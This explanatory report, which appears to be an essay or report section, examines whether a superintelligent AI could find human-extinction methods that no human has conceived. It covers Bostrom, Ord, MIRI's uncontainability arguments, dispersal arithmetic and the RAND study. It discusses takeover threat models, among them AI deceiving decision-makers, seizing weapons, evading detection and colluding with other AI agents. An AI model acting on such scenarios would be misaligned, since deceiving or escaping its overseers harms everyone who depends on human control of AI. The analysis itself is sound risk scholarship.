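# Could AI Find Ways to Cause Human Extinction That Humans Have Not Thought Of?

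## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers have studied its possible causes for several decades, and their list of causes has grown along with science. In 1900 nobody could have listed nuclear war, because the physics behind the bomb had not been discovered. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of transformative technology, says that around 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem without endangering the species, but by around 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence. People drawing up the list today also don't know what later science will add. What is missing from it, and would an AI far more capable than any human find the missing causes?

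In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly, ranked roughly from most to least probable in his view. He put "something unforeseen" seventh, above asteroid impacts and natural disease. He wrote that it would be foolish to feel confident that people had already imagined every significant risk. An entry of this kind is a catch-all, which is probability set aside for possibilities that nobody has named.

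In this report, an extinction method is a causal route by which everyone could die, whether somebody intends that result or it is a side effect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes both kinds. It sorts AI-related killings of humanity by who intended them: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. In the unintended case, machines come to dominate the economy, their solar panels and other infrastructure displace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. Because the taxonomy sorts by intention, the same method could appear under several headings.

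Their word "omnicide" covers the killing of all or *almost* all humans, but killing almost all humans may not cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a disease lethal to 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. This report uses "extinction" in Vermeer's strict sense, which excludes a catastrophe that leaves a viable group of survivors, though Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, notes that such a catastrophe might set off wars or collapses that later cause extinction.

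Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nielsen's working definition adds that such a system can act in the physical world. He stresses that it would still be subject to physics, chemistry, economics and the limits of computation. A superintelligence could therefore be much smarter than us without knowing everything, a distinction that matters for the arguments below.

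### The present list

Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reviews the causes that scholars currently take seriously. The probabilities it gives often come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the probability of each risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Cause | What ÓhÉigeartaigh reports |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid impact | An impact like the one 66 million years ago would threaten extinction, though some scholars expect survivors. The chance that a body over 1 km wide hits in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. |
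| Volcanic eruption | Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could do it. Vast lava floods conceivably could, but they come once in 20 to 30 million years. |
| Exploding stars | Severe loss of the ozone layer, about once in 250 to 500 million years. |
| Climate change | Ord and others find the direct risk very low. Critics answer that researchers have neglected the worst cases. |
| Ecological damage | It weakens civilisation, but a direct link to full extinction appears implausible. |
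| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely as the main cause. He knows of no credible work that sets out a pathway. |
| Engineered organisms | Estimates run from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century. |
| Mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) | In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards them. |
| Nuclear war | Billions could die in the famine that follows. Direct extinction appears unlikely. |
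| Artificial intelligence | Losing control of a system with superhuman planning ability is the AI scenario tied most directly to extinction. Experts disagree sharply about it. |
| Physics experiments | The most favoured theories put the risk at zero; some alternatives do not. |
| Technologies not yet developed | Plausibly the greatest direct risk of all. |

Mirror bacteria are not on Bostrom's 2002 list, so the published list of threats has grown within a generation. More strikingly, the verdict in the right-hand column is often "probably not by itself". ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and outpace humanity's ability to learn and respond. He thinks even several of these threats combined would struggle to meet those conditions.

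The exceptions are AI and undeveloped technology, the two rows with the least detail about how extinction would happen. AI is an agent, or a tool that agents use, rather than a way of dying. ÓhÉigeartaigh offers only an illustration of how it could cause extinction, in which a system indifferent to human survival modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale. "Technologies not yet developed" by definition specifies no route to extinction. The list could mean either that the real danger lies in what nobody has worked out yet, or that scholars assign the most danger where nobody can check their claims.

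For natural hazards, the record of human survival limits how high the risk can be from unidentified causes as well as known ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural causes carry a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. The risk may be higher now because modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not, and Bostrom warns that observers will always find a history of survival behind them, however lucky it was. Still, the record cannot limit the risk from a technology that has never existed, so any dangerous gap in the list of hazards is much more likely to be among the man-made ones.

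In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates about a 1 in 30 chance that "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, according to the table reproduced in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. (An existential catastrophe includes outcomes short of extinction that permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) This estimate should not be used for this report's question, because Ord separately estimates the risk from AI that does not share human aims, at about 1 in 10. An AI that killed everyone by a method nobody had thought of would presumably fall under that second estimate.

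### Four sets of methods

"Have humans thought of everything?" is hard to answer partly because it can refer to four different sets.

The widest set contains every method that the laws of nature allow on the Earth as it is. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether any arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world if it were created. The answer depends on physics and not on AI. Nielsen found that people's intuitions about such questions vary a great deal. A process that spreads by converting its surroundings can start very small, so he thinks the obvious reason to answer no, that great destruction needs great energy, is a poor one. His nearest real case is from about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes that had evolved a new form of photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen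 and very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

A smaller set contains the achievable methods, but "achievable" has a definite meaning only once we specify who would carry out the method, with what resources and in how much time. In another of his oracle questions, Nielsen asks whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could follow a simple recipe to build a device that destroys the world. He calls such a recipe a "recipe for ruin", and Bostrom calls the possibility that one exists the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Recipes for ruin are a special case, because a method could be far beyond the teenager but within reach of a large state or a superintelligence that controlled factories.

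A conceived method is one that some person has already described. Some of these descriptions are unpublished. Nielsen, for example, cut a section on particular viruses from the printed version of his 2026 talk because he saw no good reason to collect such details in public, and other authors have surely done the same. An unconceived method is a physically possible one that no human has yet described, even privately.

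The last set contains the methods that humans could conceive in principle, given enough time and effort. Some thinkers hold that humans can in principle understand anything, in which case this set includes every physically possible method. Others expect it to leave some of those methods out.

The things humans have conceived of include some that are impossible and leave out some real dangers. In 1954, the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly believed that one of the two forms of lithium in the device would stay inert. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The test shows that outstanding scientists, working on a weapon they had every reason to understand, could overlook a lethal property of a material they had chosen themselves. It cannot show that undiscovered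 extinction methods exist, since it was nowhere near an extinction event.

People also imagine dangers that do not exist. In the late 1960s chemists thought they had made "polywater", a dense new form of water that collected in fine glass tubes. Time's *Unnatural Water* (1969) reported a warning from the physicist Frank Donahoe that polywater, once released, might feed on natural water and stop all life processes. According to PBS's *Polywater*, a paper in *Science* established in January 1971 that polywater did not exist, at least not in the form its discoverers supposed. A longer list of imagined dangers, whether written by a person or an AI, is therefore not necessarily a more complete list of real ones.

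### What "bounded by human intelligence" can mean

People who make the claim often say that the known methods are limited by human intelligence. This can mean limited to what humans *have* thought of or to what they are *able* to think of, and the two are easy to confuse. The journalist Jesus Diaz writes in *Humans should fear AI not for the reasons we imagine* that the scenario to fear is the "unimaginable" one, which nobody can prevent because it is absolutely unknown. But humans may be able to imagine a scenario even if nobody has thought of it yet.

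Nuclear war was missing from the list in 1900, but it was within human ability, since humans went on to invent the weapons. The example that opened this section therefore supports only the weaker reading and gives no evidence of methods that humans could never think of.

No one could produce a worked example of the stronger reading, because describing a method means a human has thought of it. Nielsen observes that any pathway humans can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. This makes the stronger reading awkward to argue for or against, since examples would be missing whether or not such methods exist.

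The weaker reading may be enough to worry about. If a superintelligence found within a few years a danger that human science would have taken three centuries to find, humans would face it unprepared. Speed is Nielsen's main concern. He describes the threats known so far as the discoveries of "a very slow-moving species", and expects a superintelligence to find unknown ones ten or a hundred times faster, or more.

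### Three steps that can fail separately

The claim comes apart into three steps:

1. Unconceived extinction methods exist.
2. A superintelligence would find some of them.
3. Finding them would add materially to the risk of human extinction.

Nielsen's oracle already separates the first two, and he is explicit that the second does not follow from the first. The distance between present human understanding and a complete understanding of the universe is probably enormous. A superintelligence could cover a lot of it and still leave the fatal parts untouched. (His own intuition is that such methods exist and that a near-future system could find them, but he offers this as an intuition.)

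He names three barriers to it. Some thoughts may be too hard even for a superintelligence to find. Some discoveries need expensive equipment. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build a giant accelerator. And some facts are accidents of history that can only be learned by observation. Theory alone might show that something like DNA was possible, but not that humans in particular use DNA. Where scientists already have accurate theories, he expects a superintelligence to get much further by thinking alone. The second step is therefore more likely to hold for some kinds of method than for others.

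The third step, which is the easiest to skip, is to compare the probability that everyone dies if a superintelligence can use any method it finds with the probability that everyone dies if it can use only methods humans have already conceived. The first probability minus the second is how much unconceived methods add to the risk. The difference could be small because the new methods are no easier to carry out than the old ones, or because the old ones would have sufficed. Someone can accept the first two steps and still think the difference is close to zero.

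People take five positions on these steps. Those who think a superintelligence would find methods humans cannot foresee accept all three. Those who stress physics and logistics doubt that the first step yields many workable methods, and they reject the third because any method would still have to be carried out against a large and scattered population. Those who think human understanding has no limits accept the first step but only the weaker reading of the second, that an AI might find methods sooner than humans but none that humans could not understand. Those who think known methods are already enough can accept the first two steps and reject the third. The remaining critics deny that a method nobody can name is evidence for the second or third step, without claiming that any step is false.

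## The view that superintelligence would find methods humans cannot foresee

The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They compare humanity's chances to those of an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. Part of their reason, according to Jakub Kraus's review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is that such a system could discover strategies humans cannot currently anticipate, using science they do not yet understand.

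Put as premises, the strongest version of their case about methods goes roughly like this:

1. AI ability will not stop at the human level. A system that reaches that level will soon go well past it.
2. The physical world is a *rich domain*. It is too large for humans to have found the best strategies in it, and they understand it too poorly to say what cannot be done.
3. In a rich domain, an agent that thinks better than humans will find strategies they have missed, including some that depend on facts they do not know.
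4. Nobody can say in advance what those strategies are, but an agent much more capable than its opponents will probably get what it aims at anyway.
5. The superintelligence will aim at something that leaves no room for humans.
6. So it will probably cause human extinction, and it may well use a method that no human has described.

There is a separate published debate about whether AI systems will have such aims. Even if they do not, a person could give a superintelligence a murderous aim, so the question of methods still arises. It therefore helps to grant premise 5 and look at the others.

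MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI won't stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips. All this makes a long halt at the human level look unlikely. Go is weaker evidence about how fast an AI would discover new things about nature, because a Go program can practise on an exact copy of the game, and no such copy of the world exists.

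### Predicting the result but not the moves

You can be confident about where a plan will end without knowing the plan, as chess players often are. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers had built a program that played better than they did, so they couldn't predict all its moves, but they still knew it would try to win.

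Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, has an entry on *Vingean uncertainty*, the state of being less sure of a smart agent's particular actions and more sure of the final outcome. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human of greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry explicitly rejects the idea that humans can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

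They use a thought experiment to show how the two kinds of belief differ. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and at every turn you must say how likely each legal move is. Even a poor player can do this honestly, for example by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery, using your percentages. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your percentages leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses each move because it helps it win.

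The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue shows when one of them makes a move you thought unlikely. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move x. Deep Blue plays a move z only if EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y. If you thought x was the best move and Deep Blue plays z, you learn that EU[z] > EU[x]. Move x may be worse than you thought, but z also had to beat every other move, so z is probably better than you realised, and you should expect to do worse in the rest of the game. RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery, so an unlikely move from it is probably a bad one, and you should expect to win sooner.

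Someone who goes through the known extinction methods one at a time, finds each unlikely to work and concludes that the total risk is small may be treating a superintelligence like RandomBlue. However, people can be confident in Deep Blue because they have watched chess programs win and know that the rules allow checkmate. They have no equivalent evidence that a superintelligence could cause human extinction. The more skilled player can also lose, since a large enough handicap in pieces can cancel a large advantage in skill.

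The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that humans cannot predict a superintelligence's actions precisely and consistently, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

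The proof shows only that no person could predict every decision a superintelligence makes. People might still predict many of them, including every move in a simple game. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still beat chance, and he suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He also quotes people who think that quite a lot about a superintelligence is predictable. Bostrom expected it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Most importantly for the question of extinction, the proof is about an agent's choices, not their effects, so an AI could be unpredictable in Yampolskiy's sense and still have no way of killing everyone.

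### Rich domains

In some domains extra intelligence soon stops helping. A careful child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a superintelligence that could act only by marking the grid could not beat that child, because the game is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the game as a case where humans can "contain" a smarter agent, meaning that they can think of everything it might do.

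*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that it meets two conditions. The first is that its strategies are too many and too irregular for humans to find all the best ones. The second is that humans cannot easily use what they know about how it works to set absolute limits on what can happen or which goals an agent can reach. The physical world meets both conditions. Chess played strictly by the rules meets only the first, because no human can search all the possible games, but anyone can show that the white king will never leave the board.

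*Rich domain* also arranges examples from narrow to rich, starting with tic-tac-toe as pure logic, then chess and Go in the same form. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than pure Go because real players have bodies and bank accounts. In Arbital's hypothetical example, a tic-tac-toe program uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. *Rich domain* also mentions an actual evolutionary algorithm that formed a radio out of transistors in order to make a clock circuit. The last examples are the human brain, the Internet and, richest of all, the whole real world.

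So tic-tac-toe limits what an agent can achieve only if the agent can't act outside the grid. Any AI that can talk to people or send data already has a wider range of actions.

### The air conditioner

An agent in a rich domain might surprise people mildly, with a plan they had overlooked but would recognise as good once they saw it. Yudkowsky and those who argue like him mean a stronger kind of surprise, and their standard example is about cooling a house.

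Someone in the tenth century who was asked how people of the twentieth century would cool their homes could understand the question and give sensible answers, such as building somewhere cooler or leading water from a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of air conditioning. They could then be given the complete drawings of an air conditioner, in which an electric compressor squeezes a fluid inside a sealed loop of pipe. This makes the fluid hot, and it gives off that heat outdoors. The fluid then passes through a narrow valve into a stretch of pipe at low pressure, where it evaporates and becomes cold enough to draw heat out of the room.

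The tenth-century reader sees a metal box with pipes and no ice or running water. To expect it to cool anything, they would have to know how pressure affects the temperature of a fluid, and that electricity can run a pump. Even someone who produced the exact drawings by luck would not expect the machine to work. Thinking harder about the drawings would help very little, because the reader lacks facts about nature.

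The definition of strong uncontainability follows from this case once the details of houses are taken out. One party has a strategy that works. The other party, even with an exact description of the strategy, expects it to fail, and would change its mind only on learning some further facts. Let s be the strategy, K what the observer knows, and F the missing facts. The observer has a full description of s throughout, and:

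P(s succeeds | K) is low, but P(s succeeds | K and F) is high.

An agent is *strongly uncontainable* for an observer in a domain if it has strategies like this in that domain. The same agent can be easy to contain in other domains. For people in the tenth century, people from the twentieth would have been strongly uncontainable at cooling houses, but not at tic-tac-toe.

A strategy can meet the definition even if the observer could eventually understand it. The tenth-century householder has the same kind of brain as a modern engineer and could learn the necessary physics in a few years. The air conditioner example therefore supports the claim that an AI could use an extinction method humans wouldn't recognise in time, but not the claim that some methods are permanently beyond human understanding.

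It also took humans about nine centuries to collect the missing facts, and they used experiments as well as thought. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that experiments take time. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their book's online supplement, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times faster. For the same reason, a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than humans would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. They reply that more intelligent minds would learn more from each experiment, design faster and more informative ones, and run more of them in parallel. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much time they would save, and a superintelligence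 that needed fifty years of laboratory work would be a very different threat from one that needed a month.

### Guns and helicopters

In a second analogy, Yudkowsky makes the unknown technology a weapon. He told it on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, and *Foyle's Shortform* includes it. An Aztec on the coast sees a ship approaching that is bigger than any his people could build. Somebody works out how many men could fit on it and is reassured, because Aztec warriors are strong. Somebody else suggests that the strangers might also have better weapons, perhaps "magic sticks" that they point at you, the sticks make a noise, and you fall over. Another person replies that this is made up, since nobody knows how to make a stick like that.

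The sceptic in the story is making a mistake, because his inability to make a gun is no evidence that the strangers don't have one. Their ship is some evidence that they have other things he can't make, but nobody on the shore could work out from it what those things were or how much harm they would do.

The story also fits the actual conquest badly. According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Hernán Cortés beat a far more numerous enemy by exploiting timing and allying with peoples who resented Aztec rule. *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* opens by saying that the conquistadors did nothing magical. The Aztecs had an empire of their own and understood alliances well. Although war and epidemics killed enormous numbers of people, the Aztecs did not go extinct, and more than a million people in Mexico still speak their language. The story also depends on which ship arrives. Norse settlers reached North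 America around the year 1000 with iron weapons and excellent ships, and according to the sagas, hostility from the people already living there helped drive them out.

In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares humans facing a superintelligence to a chimpanzee facing humans. The chimpanzee might feel safe once it had climbed a tree, because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Alexander asks what strategies are as far beyond humans as a helicopter is beyond a chimpanzee. Unlike the air conditioner in the earlier example, the helicopter could never be understood by the one facing it, however much it was taught. But Alexander also suggests that the jump from chimpanzee to human may have happened only once. Humans can already tell stories about starships, though they can't build them, so the remaining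 advances may be ones humans can imagine and somebody may or may not manage to build.

Alexander's essay is useful because he looked for a real example of an AI doing something humans could not have foreseen. OpenAI's model o3, new at the time, seemed able to work out where a photograph had been taken from almost no visible clues. Alexander gave it five hard pictures, four of them his own unpublished photographs, after removing the hidden location data and flipping the images. From some rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, o3 correctly placed him near Gorak Shep in Nepal. From a featureless plain, it named the right region on the Texas–New Mexico border, though its exact guess was about 110 miles off. It wrongly placed a California dormitory in Ohio and a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. The last picture showed the Mekong River, zoomed in until it was a brown rectangle. The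 Mekong was o3's fourth guess, and became its first when Alexander told it the year.

o3's success at guessing where photos were taken unsettled Alexander at first. Then he noticed that it seemed to be using clues a human could follow, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky, and that it failed when there was too little to go on. Sam Patterson, an expert GeoGuessr player, lost to o3 only narrowly. Goedecke later found, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, that newer models lacked whatever had made o3 good at the task. The ability that Alexander had considered as a possible example of a method beyond human understanding was therefore probably a human skill taken a bit further. This is only one test of one model far below superintelligence, but it shows how easily an impressive result can seem inexplicable before anyone has checked it.

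### How much of nature is already known

The most direct debate is about how well humans know the domains in which an AI would act. Arbital lists two arguments for strong uncontainability and two against, which Yampolskiy reproduces.

One argument for this view is that some domains are complicated and only partly understood. In human psychology, for example, people have often been astonished by newly discovered ways of exploiting one another. Another argument is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were *Homo sapiens*, so there is little reason to think the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

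The historical argument is good evidence that a lot remains to be discovered, but weaker evidence about where those discoveries will be. Physicists have tested the laws that govern ordinary matter far more thoroughly than people in the tenth century had tested any of their ideas about nature. A new law that showed up only at extreme energies might be of no use to an AI on Earth. Biology and psychology are much less well understood, and a surprising discovery in either field would not require new laws of physics.

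Arbital's contributors observe that some domains do seem well understood. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. But nuclear reactions can turn one element into another, so chemists can rule out only the chemical methods of making gold. An alchemist who knew all of chemistry but no nuclear physics could have been right about every reagent and still wrong to conclude that gold was impossible to make. Similarly, a proof that one extinction method would fail does not rule out extinction by other methods.

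Their remaining argument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that humans see no sign of anyone else in a vast, old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, so it is weak evidence against such physics and against agents with that much power. This seems right, and it suggests some limit on what a superintelligence could do to the galaxy. But human extinction could happen without anything visible from another star, so the absence of visitors is almost no evidence of a limit on what a superintelligence could do to people on Earth.

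### From a better strategy to a deadly one

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would have better strategies than any human, including some that humans would not recognise, it does not follow that any of those strategies would kill everyone. I think the inference from better strategies to human extinction is the weakest in their argument.

Even the best possible strategy may not achieve a given goal. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player cannot force a win against a competent opponent. Twentieth-century engineers could cool a house far better than anyone in the tenth century, but no technology can cool one below absolute zero. Better strategies bring an agent closer to the limit of what is possible, but whether human extinction falls within that limit is a separate question.

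Calling the world a rich domain doesn't show that a superintelligence could cause extinction by methods humans cannot foresee. A domain counts as rich partly because humans don't know enough to easily set limits on what might happen in it. Being unable to prove that a method is impossible is a reason to give it some probability, but it may still be impossible.

We know checkmate is possible in chess because the rules allow it and players deliver it every day, but nobody has ever made humanity extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh's conditions for extinction are also much harder to meet than the conditions for winning a contest. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence could develop technologies we would have a hard time imagining now, and that these would probably give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Even if he is right, that advantage might not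 lead to extinction, because people can survive a decisive defeat.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reply, that the AI need not look for a way to kill people. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they explain that it is hard to predict exactly which technologies a superintelligence would use, but easier to predict that those technologies would run close to the physical limits. In their book's story, the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Almost any large project needs energy and materials, so an AI indifferent to humans could take what they need to live without aiming to kill them.

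This reply describes a deadly outcome, but humans have already thought of it, and Critch and Tsimerman's unintended scenario ends in much the same way. We still don't know how the AI would get into a position to do this while humans tried to stop it. On this version of the argument, strategies humans haven't thought of matter mainly as ways of gaining power, and the method of killing could be one we already know.

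Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could have stopped the AI at each obstacle it gets past in the book's story. Laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the dangerous one. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to prevent any single one from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. The air conditioner example does not settle this disagreement, because no one in the tenth century was trying to prevent its invention.

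Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests that forecasters can make some progress without predicting a superintelligence's moves. They can choose a specific technology, make explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long that AI would need to develop it. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too. Work of this kind has sometimes succeeded long in advance. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it selected successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

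The procedure can show that a technology is within reach, but only if somebody has already named that technology. A negative result would be less conclusive, because a smarter AI might still build a device that the expert-level AIs could not, or might find another route that nobody had thought to analyse. Defenders of the view can always give this answer, so some critics call the view unfalsifiable.

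## The view that physics and logistics keep the list of methods short

A critic can accept that a superintelligence's plan is unpredictable and still argue that it would probably fail, because very few plans could cause human extinction. Any extinction method, whether or not anyone has described it, has to work on 8 billion people who are spread over the planet and subject to the laws of nature, and humans know a good deal about the people, the planet and the laws.

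### Numerous, scattered and adaptable

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the case for extinction must be made separately from the case for catastrophe. A financial collapse, a regional war or a worldwide failure of communications would not by itself kill everyone, because people live far apart, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and adapt. An AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. Intelligence alone would not provide one, because an AI's effect on the world also depends on its resources, authority and ability to coordinate with people and other systems.

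The arithmetic supports this argument. Vermeer's hypothetical disease would leave about 800,000 of 8 billion people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. If the threshold is 4,000, the disease would leave 200 times that many people alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to spare just one person in two million.

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, puts the minimum viable population lower still, at 100 to 1,000. She thinks extinction would be "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99 percent of people died, much of the infrastructure was in ruins and the climate was temporarily much colder. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Stored food would keep people alive while they learned to produce their own, and one to two billion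 people are probably subsistence farmers already. As evidence against her view, she considers the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 fit and well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But the survivors of a global catastrophe would probably include people somewhere with the right local skills.

She supports this with a toy calculation. Suppose the survivors live in n separate groups, and each group has a probability q of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent,

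P(extinction) = qⁿ.

If the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000 and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With only 80 groups and the same 99 percent chance for each, it rises to 45 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the word "independent". A drought in one valley doesn't cause a drought on another continent, but a superintelligence that went looking for survivors would threaten all the groups at once. Let c be the probability that some common cause kills every group. Then

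P(extinction) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

If c is 10 percent, the probability of extinction is at least 10 percent however many groups there are. Rodriguez warns that her calculation understates the danger when the groups' fates are correlated, and she was studying collapse, not the pursuit of survivors. Dispersal is therefore good protection against an unguided disaster but much weaker protection against an agent that keeps acting afterward.

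### The RAND study

In May 2025 Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tests this view. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. According to Vermeer in Scientific American, they hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought humans were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. A single convincing scenario would prove them wrong, and they looked for one in three technologies.

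The RAND team started with nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, and the team concluded that some people would most likely survive if all of them were fired. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would send less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team considered an AI with an official role in nuclear decisions, an AI that deceived the people making those decisions, and an AI that seized control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

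The team could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Vermeer writes that pathogens could probably be made to kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, so the AI would have to find and kill them some other way.

The remaining technology was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The team did not think ordinary climate change would cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But an industrial effort to heat the planet as much as possible could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The hypothesis may have survived, but only because the team found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

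This result is a problem for the dispersal argument. Bombs and infections have to reach each group of people, so distance and isolation help. A change in the climate reaches every group without anyone having to find them, which raises c in the formula above. The result also shows that people can overlook an extinction method within a cause they already know about. Scholars had rated the direct extinction risk from climate change as very low. Vermeer's team agreed about ordinary emissions, but reached a different answer when it considered what someone could do on purpose.

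The study also lists four capabilities that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these capabilities would fail. The last is probably the hardest to meet at present, because the power stations and data centres would stop soon after the people who run them died. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes a sceptic whose case rests mainly on this point. He expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so he thinks an AI that brought down civilisation would stop running too, and some humans would survive. This argument no longer holds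 once robots can maintain the machines, and an AI could wait until then. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

The first capability, an objective of causing extinction, may not always be necessary. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which may well be true of the three it examined. But the team did not examine Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which a machine economy starves people by taking over their farmland, without needing an objective of causing extinction.

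A more basic limitation is in the hypothesis, which covers only scenarios that someone can describe. An unconceived method could never have refuted it, because nobody could have put such a method in front of the team. So even a complete success for the hypothesis would have been a result about conceived methods. (The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar. A scenario that would probably kill everyone might not meet it.)

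The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. The Observatory argues that by choosing those fields, the team was trying to predict the choices of something vastly smarter than itself. It adds that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later by any means it liked.

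A reader replied in the comments that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that a critic of the study should start by naming a strategy it had missed. The tools would be limited, but the set could still be long, and it could include tools nobody has listed. Even a few tools can allow many methods, as in chess, where each player has only 16 pieces and nobody can list all the ways to win. An AI could also use its first tools to make others. But it could get new tools only by using the ones it had, through purchases, construction and deliveries that take time and that people might notice.

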